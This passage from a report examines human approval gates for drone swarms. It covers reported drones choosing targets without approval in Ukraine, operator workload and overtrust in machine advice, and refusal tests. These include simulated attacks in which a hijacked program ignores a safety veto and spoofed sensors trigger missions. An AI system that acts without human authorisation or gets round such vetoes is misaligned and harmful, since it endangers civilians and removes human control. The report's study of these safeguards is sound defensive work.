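Standing approval becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Suppose a road through the approved area carries an average of six civilian vehicles an hour, arriving independently. The chance that at least one appears is 18% in two minutes, 63% in ten minutes and more than 99% in an hour. The software has to distinguish each one from a military vehicle. Per-target approval carries this risk only for the time between the operator's answer and the attack, usually a minute or two.

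### Two reports of killing without approval

In 2026, reports emerged of two attacks in which drones allegedly chose their targets without human approval, though the evidence for each is different.

The earlier attack reportedly took place in mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist, which published his account in June 2026. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything they recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

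Nobody has published video of the attack, and the account comes from one person in the industry. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an August commentary in Small Wars Journal, notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a legal scholar's case for new rules, states as fact that the swarm killed at least two combatants. That may be true, but bodies found afterwards do not show which drone killed them or how it chose them, especially where many other weapons were in use.

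The other attack killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported on 24 August that a Russian drone had chosen its own target there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, and specialists who examined the wreckage, concluded that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that software picked the exact target on arrival, probably propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a nearby building instead.

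The deaths are not in dispute, and there is physical evidence of the type of drone. Rzeczpospolita's Polish report, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, says the reporters saw small Nvidia computers inside two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. Ukrainian specialists also read an unencrypted module and found terrain pictures and code that they said showed the system had been trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but that alone proves little, because a drone on a fixed route does not need one.

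The claim that software chose the target on 6 July is still an inference. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. Requiring a human to approve each target might not have saved the three people, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city might well have approved the propane tanks as a target.

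Ukraine's official position is that a human must confirm each target. But Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians. According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy says the government is discussing with companies whether to loosen its ban.

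### Whether approval can keep up with the war

Supporters of standing approval argue that an army often cannot reply to its drones in time. Jamming cuts the radio link, and a drone that has to wait for permission may lose its target or be shot down. According to The Decoder, Auterion head Lorenz Meier said drones using the company's software hit every target in early use in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40% for manually flown drones that lost their link. These figures come from the company that sells the software, and Meier expected its hit rate to fall.

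That report's example is a drone that continues towards a tank someone has already marked, so it supports letting a drone finish an approved attack, which is a much smaller step than letting it choose a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that onboard software can lock onto a target from up to two kilometres away. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 100 seconds, so a person can approve the target before the drone enters a jammed zone around it. A person can't approve each target if jamming blocks the video before anyone has found one.

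The need for speed is a stronger argument against asking a human when the swarm is large. A Ukrainian operator told The Economist, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Pasika had stopped massed assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones, even though its operators identify the targets. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, an air-defence battery with 64 interceptor drones that fly at up to 450 km/h. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* reports that two people would run it and an operator would still give the final command to strike. That design might fail against fifty incoming drones at once. Incoming drones have nobody on board, so they are a relatively easy case for standing approval.

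The remaining argument is that rivals won't wait for human approval. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that if one side fields swarms that attack without it, others will feel compelled to automate their own defences. He treats this as a danger and wants states to agree on limits. The pressure is real, since both sides in Ukraine have reportedly run such tests. But that pressure doesn't show that the resulting weapons are better, and no public comparison of the "Terminator" drones with human pilots exists.

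Opponents reply that a person cannot judge in advance whether a target will be lawful. The law of war requires an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. A commander who approves an area at noon knows what kind of vehicle the drones will look for, but not whether a family will be standing beside it at 12:20. A soldier may also surrender or be wounded in the meantime, and attacking that soldier would then be unlawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that learning software responds to so many features of its surroundings that people often cannot tell why it acted as it did.

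Each side accepts part of the other's position. Fink and Westlake, who sell autonomy technology, want a human to make the final decision and warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad intelligence. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but only to restrict the others. Mako accepts software that detects and identifies targets, and opposes pushing for a complete treaty ban because adversaries may ignore it.

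Opponents of standing approval have to accept that some judgement always comes before the strike. An artillery shell fired from 15 kilometres away is in the air for more than half a minute, and nobody can recall it. The disagreement is therefore about how much can change between a person's decision and the explosion. Much less can change during a short delay on an open field than during an hour in a village. The army should approve each target individually whenever people may be in or near it. Standing approval is easier to justify for strikes on equipment with no crew, such as incoming drones, in a small area and for a few minutes.

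### Which approvals lapse when the link is lost

An approval given while an operator is watching depends on the operator being able to withdraw it. The operator can't do that once the link fails, so approvals for more harmful actions should expire sooner. The times below are based on the fire service's 20-second wait before a drone starts its lost-link routine.

| Approval | After the link is lost |
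|---|---|
| Sweep a strip or relay radio | Continues until the lost-link routine starts, or until the order expires if an army has chosen to continue |
| Take a closer look | The current one may finish within its time limit; no new ones |
| Follow a person | Ends after 20 seconds; the drone records the last position |
| Match a face | Ends at once |
| Direct evacuees | Ends at once; the recorded message without directions may continue |
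| Jam a transmitter | Ends at once |
| Send positions to artillery | Ends at once |
| Strike one approved target | May finish within 60 seconds if the drone has kept the target in view |
| Strike any target of a given kind in an area | Ends at once |

The row on artillery matters because a drone can lose contact with its operator while its radio link to the guns still works. The drone should then hold its sightings until headquarters can see them. Scaleout's drones store detections and send them when a link returns. Each stored position needs a timestamp, because a truck moving at 10 metres per second could be six kilometres away after ten minutes.

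Advance signatures should also lapse when nobody can reach the operator. In the protocol by Qin and colleagues, a token signed in advance keeps working within its limits during that time, while requests for a live signature wait for as long as the owner's policy allows. The fire service should cancel the token instead, so that a drone out of contact behind a ridge can lose permissions but not gain any.

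Owners also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A swarm like Swarmer's, whose operator transmits once a minute, cannot treat 20 seconds of silence as a failure. It might wait for two missed transmissions, but a drone flying at 12 metres per second can travel 1.4 kilometres in two minutes, so the swarm's approvals need to be narrower from the start.

An army will object, with reason, to the last row of the table, because an enemy could stop an attack with a jammer. An army that wants its drones to go on choosing targets without a link should have to authorize this in the mission order before launch, after the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for most such weapons. The software should never enable it in response to jamming.

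When contact returns, lapsed approvals should stay lapsed until someone renews them, because the situation may have changed. The man on the track may have reached his family, and the truck covered by an officer's approval may now be parked outside a clinic.

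## Check that the person approving has time to judge

An approval gate protects people only if the operator has time to look at each request before answering it. Software can require a signature before a drone follows anyone, but it can't ensure that the signer looked at the picture. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, no mission started without authorisation, but a script did the authorising, so the results leave out the time a person needs to decide. A confirmed threat also expired after ten seconds unless the sensors confirmed it again, and many people would need longer to study an unclear image.

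### Twenty drones and one operator

Suppose each of the fire service's 20 drones asks for approval once every ten minutes on average, so the operator gets two requests a minute. If each takes 20 seconds to answer, the operator is busy two thirds of the time, which seems manageable.

But the requests don't arrive evenly. Three may come at once, followed by a minute of silence. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time from request to answer is:

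average time = 1 ÷ (answers possible per minute − requests per minute)

The operator can answer three requests a minute and receives two, so a request takes an average of 1 ÷ (3 − 2), or one minute, with 40 seconds spent waiting and 20 seconds in front of the operator. A drone cruising at 12 m/s flies 720 metres in that minute. In this model, 48% of requests take longer than 44 seconds, which is how long a drone waiting at 100 metres can keep a walker in view. The operator would therefore often be deciding about someone the drone can no longer see.

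| Time to answer one request | Operator busy | Average time from request to answer | Distance flown at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 33% | 15 s | 180 m |
| 20 s | 67% | 60 s | 720 m |
| 25 s | 83% | 150 s | 1.8 km |
| 28 s | 93% | 7 minutes | 5 km |
| 30 s | 100% | Grows without limit | No limit |

If the operator spends 30 seconds on each request, they can answer exactly as many as arrive on average. But they can't make up the time they spend idle in quiet spells, so the backlog keeps growing.

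In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and answer times vary widely. One operator takes requests in order, does nothing else and never rests. If every answer took exactly 20 seconds, the average time from request to answer would fall from 60 seconds to 40. A real search would probably have longer delays than the model, because several drones may reach the same campsite together and the operator also has to watch the map and talk on the radio.

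The model also lets a drone send new requests while an earlier one is waiting. If each drone stopped and hovered until it got an answer, the queue could never exceed 20. With 30-second answers, about three drones would be hovering at any moment, and a drone would wait nearly two minutes on average for its answer.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, applies the same mathematics to teams of several operators. It concludes that an owner who decides which actions need approval must also decide how many people will answer the requests. It treats an unanswered request as refused, much as the fire service's gates do, so a swarm whose operators are overloaded might lose track of a confused survivor who wanders off.

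### How many drones one person can manage

Researchers call the number of robots one person can manage *fan-out*. The usual estimate is:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully between demands for attention, and interaction time is how long each demand takes. If a drone needs attention every 600 seconds and each demand takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 30. The next table shows what would happen to an operator given 30 drones.

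| Drones per operator | Operator busy | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 24 s |
| 10 | 33% | 30 s |
| 15 | 50% | 40 s |
| 20 | 67% | 60 s |
| 25 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The formula compares averages and leaves out waiting time, so it gives the number at which the queue breaks down. A workable number is much lower. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle small objects, a robot working with test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help in 1,365 seconds, so ten of them would occupy a shared operator 31% of the time. The paper warns that this average does not rule out many robots calling for help at once or waiting a long time.

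Fan-out also depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early experiment where people directed simulated robots in a search. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The display matters too. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for directing drones, notes that operators of larger fleets must keep switching between single drones and the whole mission. Separate camera feeds, status panels and maps make this switching harder.

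The number of drones can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second videos of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each video, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between videos, accuracy hardly changed. When it grew by eight, viewers were less accurate than with an unchanged swarm of the same size. After small reductions, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number of drones alone would explain.

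These viewers only had to notice a missing drone, which software can usually do for them, and didn't decide what a drone should do next. Still, a fire service that launches ten more drones halfway through a search should probably hold back the new drones' less urgent requests for a minute or two.

### More than 100 robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA tried much larger numbers in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which ran its last field exercise in November 2021. At an urban training site at Fort Campbell, swarms of quadcopters and ground robots gathered intelligence and then tried to find and secure a target. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. On the main days, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated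 ones.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders to groups of vehicles, such as "surveil this building", and the software usually chose which vehicles to send. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and other instruments recorded speech and noise. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable scores, 3.2% counted as overload. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

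That answer applies more to directing a swarm than to approving its requests, because the commanders didn't have to accept or reject a stream of unclear pictures. Coded tags that a camera could easily read represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and the display filtered out the less important ones. Both commanders had also helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload, probably a large part, was estimated using a model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

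The commanders' comments are more useful for designing a gate. One felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand. The software could not be trusted to choose because it was mixing real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. On another occasion, radio delays left the display at least half a minute out of date, which the same commander described as "flying blind". An operator with a delayed display may approve a request after the scene has changed.

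*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed to let one operator command more than 150 robots. One person can command that many because a single order can move dozens of them. But if each of 150 robots sent its own request every ten minutes, the operator would get 15 requests a minute and have four seconds to judge each one.

### The pull of a machine's advice

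Even an operator with plenty of time may just agree with the software. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

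| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People who saw its verdict only in a text box still changed 65.1% of their identifications when it disagreed. A plain label on an operator's screen might have a similar effect.

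The experiment probably exaggerates how often a trained operator would defer. Participants were university students and online volunteers, they could not look at the marked picture again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. This gave them some reason to defer. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military identification.

Military training does not seem to remove the effect. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a written dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for a robot adviser (20 of 41) as for a human one (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those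 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study shows that advice influences people, but not that it leads them into error.

Machine advice can also improve judgement. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 participants analysed the same 50 media articles, and a randomly chosen group used an AI tool. That group produced better analyses, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The tool was less useful when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, which is when a swarm is most likely to need a human.

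### What a deadline changes

In a 2026 study by Hermanns and Teubner, summarised by Borghoff and colleagues, people under time pressure relied more on mental shortcuts and became worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones. The effect was greatest when the task was complex or the AI unreliable.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested a task closer to a swarm operator's work. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission and could accept or reject a machine's suggestion. They caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

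Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone operators, participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell slightly, from 75 without advice to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. The paper reports that the kind of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but it reports no such effect for the deadline or the advice, so the experiment does not show that hurried participants chose differently.

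None of these studies establishes a safe minimum time. Twelve seconds was too short for the task in one study, while 15 counted as generous in another. An owner has to measure how long its operators need to judge its own requests and use that figure in the queue calculation.

### Reduce the load

The most direct remedy is for the swarm to ask less often. If it sends one request a minute instead of two, the average time to an answer falls from 60 seconds to 30, and the operator can still spend 20 seconds on each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting fixed rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible, unusual or uncertain ones to people. It gives no measurements to support this. The valley order follows the same approach by letting drones take a closer look without asking. Raising the threshold for requests also risks missing survivors,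 because some faint matches would never reach the operator.

A request can also save the operator time by showing the video, the map and the unsearched strip on one screen. Entries in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest are judged partly on whether they reduce workload. Workload alone is a poor measure of a request's quality, though, because a request can also reduce it by leaving out the evidence.

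Batching requests reduces the number of interruptions. Grouping them by place works well when four drones have detected the same campsite. Grouping them by number is riskier. If requests arrive at two a minute and are shown in batches of five, the first in each batch waits two minutes on average before the operator sees it. The operator may also approve a bad request along with four good ones in a single tap. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering robots' work and queuing their alerts, but its experiment did not measure the benefit, so the case for batching is based mostly on arithmetic.

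If two requests arrive each minute and each takes 20 seconds to answer, adding a second approver who shares the queue cuts the average wait before someone looks at a request from 40 seconds to 2.5. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can't keep up, but two people keep the average wait to about ten seconds. If both must sign every request, each still receives two a minute, and the drone has to wait for the slower one. Requiring both signatures may be worth the delay before a strike, provided each person answers without seeing the other's decision.

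Sharing also creates work. In one OFFSET shift, the two commanders divided the training site between them. One commander's workload score averaged 43, the lowest of that commander's shifts there. Nobody recorded the other's score, but that commander felt busier because of the extra talking. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 participants and eight real robots, suggests that some overlap between operators' duties may work better than strict specialisation. The fire service could give each operator half the valley and let either one answer when the other falls behind.

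A cap on drones per operator is easy to enforce. If the fire service wants requests answered within 30 seconds on average, each operator can handle up to ten drones, according to the table above, so the service needs two operators for its twenty drones. Police pilots with waivers for four drones are well below that limit. But the number of drones is only a rough guide to an operator's workload, because four drones over a crowd may send more requests than twenty over an empty hillside.

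A limit on reviewing time is more precise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI-assisted submissions, caps the total hours reviewers spend in each period. If the fire service limited approvals to half the operator's time, the operator could review 52 requests at 20 seconds each during a 35-minute search, but twenty drones would send 70. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that software at the limit slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in another reviewer.

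### Make sure the operator looks

A minimum viewing time keeps the approve button inactive for the first few seconds. This stops the fastest reflex approvals, and the experiments with short deadlines indirectly support it. It also lengthens the queue. If a minimum raises the average time spent on each request from 20 seconds to 22, the average time from request to answer rises from 60 seconds to about 83. An owner should therefore reduce the number of requests before adding a minimum viewing time.

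Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only if they ask for it. They cite a study in which such measures reduced over-trust, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from making decisions on a battlefield. Their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so recording a first judgement is probably not enough. The operator may also need to give a reason for changing it, such as "the object has wheels, not tracks".

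Planted test cases show whether the operator is catching mistakes. The software inserts a request that a careful person would refuse, such as one based on an old clip with a new timestamp, and records the operator's answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using these tests and tracking the share that reviewers catch. The software must prevent an approved test request from moving a real drone.

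If one request in twenty is a test, a 35-minute search includes only three or four tests. An operator who catches half of all planted errors would still catch three out of three one time in eight, so the fire service has to combine results from many searches. Adding the tests to the normal requests would also lengthen the average time to an answer from 60 seconds to 67. That delay is hard to justify during a rescue, and the service could run most of its tests in exercises with the same number of drones and requests.

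### When supervision may be safer than approval

Some engineers would rather test a system thoroughly and have a person supervise it than ask a tired operator to approve each action. Rieger and Manzey (2020), who studied luggage screening, note that people using a decision aid often perform worse than the aid would alone. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are mistakes, and the operator catches 20 of them but refuses 4% of the 950 good ones. The operator then approves 30 mistakes and refuses 38 good requests, for a total of 68 errors, compared with 50 if the software had acted on every request.

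Waiting for approval can also get people killed. *Who is controlling whom?* describes a drone suspected of carrying a bomb towards a sports stadium. Software proposes where defending drones should bring it down, and an operator can confirm the site or choose another. If the suspected drone flies at 20 metres per second, it gets 1.2 kilometres closer to the crowd during a one-minute wait. The operator is also unlikely to have time to check the population data behind the proposed site, so requiring approval may delay the response without adding much human judgement.

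The total number of errors is a poor guide when some errors are much worse than others. Wrongly refusing a closer look wastes a few minutes, while wrongly approving an attack on a family's car kills people. In the example, the operator prevented 20 mistakes but also made 38 needless refusals. That trade-off is well worth it when the requests are for strikes, but not when they are for closer looks.

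Supervision also depends on attention. A person watching a system that rarely fails has little reason to stay alert, and Salatino and colleagues cite research linking higher reliability to greater over-reliance. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* argues that the system's behaviour and feedback shape how far the operator trusts it, so monitoring is not an independent safeguard. Good test results don't show that the swarm will be reliable in use unless the tests included the smoke, crowds or decoys it will meet.

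This supports the valley order's standing approval for closer looks and radio relays, as long as a supervisor can stop the swarm. It also leaves time to approve rare actions with serious consequences one by one. An officer who receives three artillery requests in an hour can spend two minutes on each and be busy for only a tenth of that hour.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long reviewers look at each request, how many they approve per hour, how often they overrule the system and how old the waiting requests are. For the fire service, several patterns should raise concern:

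- The operator approves requests in four seconds when each contains ten seconds of video.
- Answers get faster as the queue gets longer, although the pictures are no easier to read.
- The operator approves faint matches as readily as clear ones.
- Nobody opens the map or asks for more video any more.
- Planted errors get through.

A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the operator may be approving requests out of habit or the software may be sending only good ones. Planting faulty requests helps to tell the two apart, because a careful operator will still refuse them.

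The effort it takes to refuse also matters. Longo warns that oversight duties can turn into prompts on a dashboard, leaving operators formally responsible but without a practical way to interrupt or disagree. When something goes wrong, the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame. An owner can check for this problem by timing how long it takes to approve a request and how long it takes to refuse one. If approving takes one tap and refusing means writing an explanation to the incident commander while six more requests wait, most operators will approve.

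## Test the limits before the swarm is used

Planted errors show whether an operator catches bad requests. The owner also needs to know whether the software refuses what it should, and a successful mission can't show that. If the fire service's drones find every volunteer hidden in a practice valley, but none of the volunteers walks away, the service still doesn't know whether the drones would follow someone without approval.

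To test a prohibition, a tester creates a case in which the swarm could easily break the rule and has a reason to, then checks that it doesn't. Each refusal test also needs a matching case, with one detail changed so that the swarm should act. Otherwise, a drone that did nothing because its battery was flat would pass.

A rule has to be specific enough for a tester to tell whether a drone has broken it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, poorly defined or untestable. A rule that a drone "respects residents' privacy" is too vague to test, but the rule could instead forbid saving pictures on the way to the search area, which a tester can check.

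### From a sensor reading to a task

Guarded Swarms, a design for controlling mixed groups of drones and ground vehicles, provides a detailed example of refusal testing. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes three cases in which the design should refuse to act. Borghoff and colleagues then built a simulator and ran the three cases in it.

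In the simulation, a small drone flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second towards a stretch of coast 400 metres square. Two quadcopters and one ground vehicle defend it. The software has to complete five steps before any of them responds:

1. **Observation.** Radar, a radio receiver, microphones and a camera report what they detect, with a time and a confidence score.
2. **Candidate.** Radar and radio reports no more than three seconds apart must both indicate a drone.
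3. **Threat.** The camera must confirm an object in the air, again within three seconds.
4. **Authorisation.** A supervisor must approve a response to that particular target.
5. **Task.** The software sends the nearest quadcopter to intercept the intruder and the ground vehicle to watch it.

Interpreted sensor reports and candidate threats expire after 4 seconds, confirmed threats after 10, and approvals after 15. The software releases a mission only while the threat and the approval are both valid, so it can't use an old approval to respond to a new intruder or a new approval to act on expired evidence.

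### Sixty runs that should end without a mission

The researchers ran each of the three refusal cases 20 times.

| Case | What the researchers changed | Where the software stopped | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The radio receiver labelled the intruder as civilian traffic | Before forming a candidate | 0 of 20 |
| Late evidence | The camera's confirmation arrived too late | Before confirming a threat | 0 of 20 |
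| No authorisation | The supervisor refused | Before releasing a mission | 0 of 20 |

The software formed a mission in all 20 runs of the unaltered scenario, so the refusals did not come from a system that never acts. When the supervisor refused, the software sent nobody, even though it confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run.

A tester should record why the swarm did nothing. In another 20 runs, the intruder came from behind, out of the camera's view, and again no mission followed. The software correctly did not act without confirmation, but a test that counted only missions would have scored those runs as successes even though the coast was undefended on that side.

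Twenty clean runs also leave room for a rule that fails occasionally. With the statistical method that Borghoff and colleagues use, the highest failure rate still consistent with *n* clean runs, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible failure rate = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 400 | 0.95% |

The formula assumes that the runs resemble the conditions the swarm will meet. All the Guarded Swarms runs used a single stretch of coast and one computer, so they show only that the program follows its specification under those conditions. Four hundred repeats of the same scene would make the estimate for that scene more precise but would add little knowledge about other scenes.

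### Put the veto outside the program it restrains

Each simulated vehicle had a safety board that used the vehicle's own sensors to veto dangerous commands, such as one to fly within 10 metres of a building. The researchers then attacked the system, running each attack at least ten times.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A forged mission, sent directly to the program that assigns tasks | The program accepted it, but the safety board stopped the drone about 6 metres from a building every time |
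| A hijacked control program that had to carry out the veto itself | The drone hit the building at 4.9 metres per second every time |
| The same hijacked program, with a separate gate between it and the autopilot | The drone stopped about 6 metres away every time |
| Invented sensor reports of a target that did not exist | The software confirmed a threat every time, and a mission followed whenever the supervisor approved |

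The second and third attacks differ only in which component enforced the veto. In the second attack, the safety board signaled the control program to stop, but the hijacked program ignored the signal and sent the autopilot about 18 unsafe commands per run. In the third, a separate gate passed on only the commands that the safety board had approved, and no unsafe command reached the autopilot. A veto has to operate outside the component it restrains. For the same reason, run-time assurance belongs in a drone's flight software or on a separate chip.

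For each limit, an owner can ask what would happen if the mission program did not follow it. If the same program proposes following a man and checks for approval, a single fault can remove both the restraint and any sign that it failed. A tester can check for this by installing a program written to break the limits and seeing which ones still work.

The invented sensor reports are harder to defend against. The supervisor's approval was the last barrier in the software, but a real supervisor would see the same false evidence. Authenticating messages between programs would stop some forgeries, but not a decoy that deceives the sensors.

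### Faults that appeared only when the system ran

The researchers found several mistakes only when they connected all the parts. In an early version, the safety boards used the computer's ordinary clock while the sensors stamped their readings with simulated time. Every reading looked out of date, so the boards vetoed every command and no vehicle could move.

The researchers later caused clock faults on purpose. With the safety board's clock stuck at zero, the drone stayed on the ground in all ten runs, which is safe but lets an attacker disable a swarm. A clock frozen at a believable time was more dangerous. When the sensors stopped sending, the board never detected that their last readings were out of date and kept treating them as current. With a working clock and a five-second limit, it detected the problem in about five seconds. Giving the safety board a simple timer that no other program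 can change would prevent both faults.

Another fault was that the software set each confirmed threat to expire ten seconds after confirmation, even if the camera evidence was already two seconds old. The intruder could therefore fly 72 metres between the observation and the threat's expiry. Borghoff and colleagues left the fault in place because correcting it would have changed all their measurements.

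The time limits also restricted the supervisor. The researchers delayed the approval by 0, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The mission went ahead in every run with a delay of 10 seconds or less and in none with a delay of 20 seconds, because the threat stayed valid for only about 18.5 seconds. This was a boundary test, a method in the Department of Defense guidebook that looks for the point at which a system's behaviour changes. The test showed that requiring a person's approval can conflict with letting threats expire, though both rules are sensible. With twenty drones sending requests, the fire service's operator would answer only about a quarter of them within 18.5 seconds. Keeping the threat valid for a minute would give a person time to think, but the intruder could fly 360 metres in that minute.

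The worst fault destroyed two simulated drones. While an approval was valid, the software reissued the mission to the nearest drone each time the sensors reconfirmed the threat. It therefore sent both drones after the same intruder, and they collided. Their safety boards were on, but each had a single forward-facing beam and could not detect a drone coming from the side, above or below. The researchers changed the software to assign each target only once.

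### What a simulator leaves out

The simulator ran the same autopilot code that flies real drones, so the flight paths are credible. Other parts were stand-ins, including the safety board, which ran as a program on the same computer. In the finished design, the board is an electronic circuit separate from the drone's software. In another test, of the board itself, one unsafe command out of 400 got past it during one run, probably because of small delays on the shared computer. The results don't show that the board would survive an attack on the whole machine.

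The simulated sensors used the intruder's true position with some noise added, so the simulation could not show whether a real camera would mistake a gull for a drone. A script replaced the supervisor, and there was no real radio network to jam. Testing how real cameras, supervisors and radio networks perform requires hardware, people and a test range.

The British Army has begun such field work. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight drones. Saab's BlueBear and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing systems. The trials let the Army judge how well each system could complete "representative battlefield tasks", and more trials will follow in 2026 and 2027.

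Dstl published no success rates for those tasks and described no test in which the swarm had to refuse an order, wait for approval or stay inside a boundary. The Army may well have run such tests, since it wants to learn how to use swarms safely as well as effectively, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether either system kept to its limits. Borghoff and colleagues reviewed public descriptions of several military programmes, including this one, and found little evidence of safety gates that would still work if someone took over the mission software.

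An army has good reason to keep some test results secret, because an enemy who knows what makes a swarm stop can create those conditions. It could still publish how many refusal tests it ran and how many the swarm passed, without saying what triggered each refusal.

Results from eight drones also don't transfer directly to twenty, because a larger swarm sends more requests and each waits longer for an answer. The fire service should run its approval tests with the full swarm in the air, or use simulated drones in place of any that are missing.

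### Four refusal tests for the valley

The fire service can test each of its four limits with one refusal case and one matching case.

| Limit | Refusal test | Matching case | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | A police officer signs an order to find a suspect, and the tester sends it directly to the drones | The incident commander signs a rescue order | No drone takes off for the police order; all take off for the rescue |
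| Data | A board with metre-high letters lies in a garden on the way to the search area | An identical board lies inside the area | No saved or transmitted picture shows the first board; the second is readable |
| Routes | An altered mission program flies a drone at the fence at 12 m/s | The normal program flies a path 60 metres inside the fence | A separate tracker never records the drone outside; the normal flight continues without interruption |
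| Escalation | An actor walks away during a closer look, and the operator does not answer | The operator approves | The drone returns to its strip; with approval, it follows for no more than two minutes |

For each limit, the service could require 400 simulated runs and 20 real ones with no violations. At two minutes each, the simulated runs would take just over 13 hours on one computer. They should vary the wind, the radio delay and the moment at which things go wrong. A single violation should fail the whole set. The maker would then have to find the cause, correct it and repeat all 400 runs, because a rule that fails once in 400 test runs may fail much more often in smoke.

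Twenty real runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. Their main purpose is to check the simulator. If a real drone needs 50 metres to stop but the simulator predicted 41, the simulated route tests are unreliable until someone corrects the simulator.

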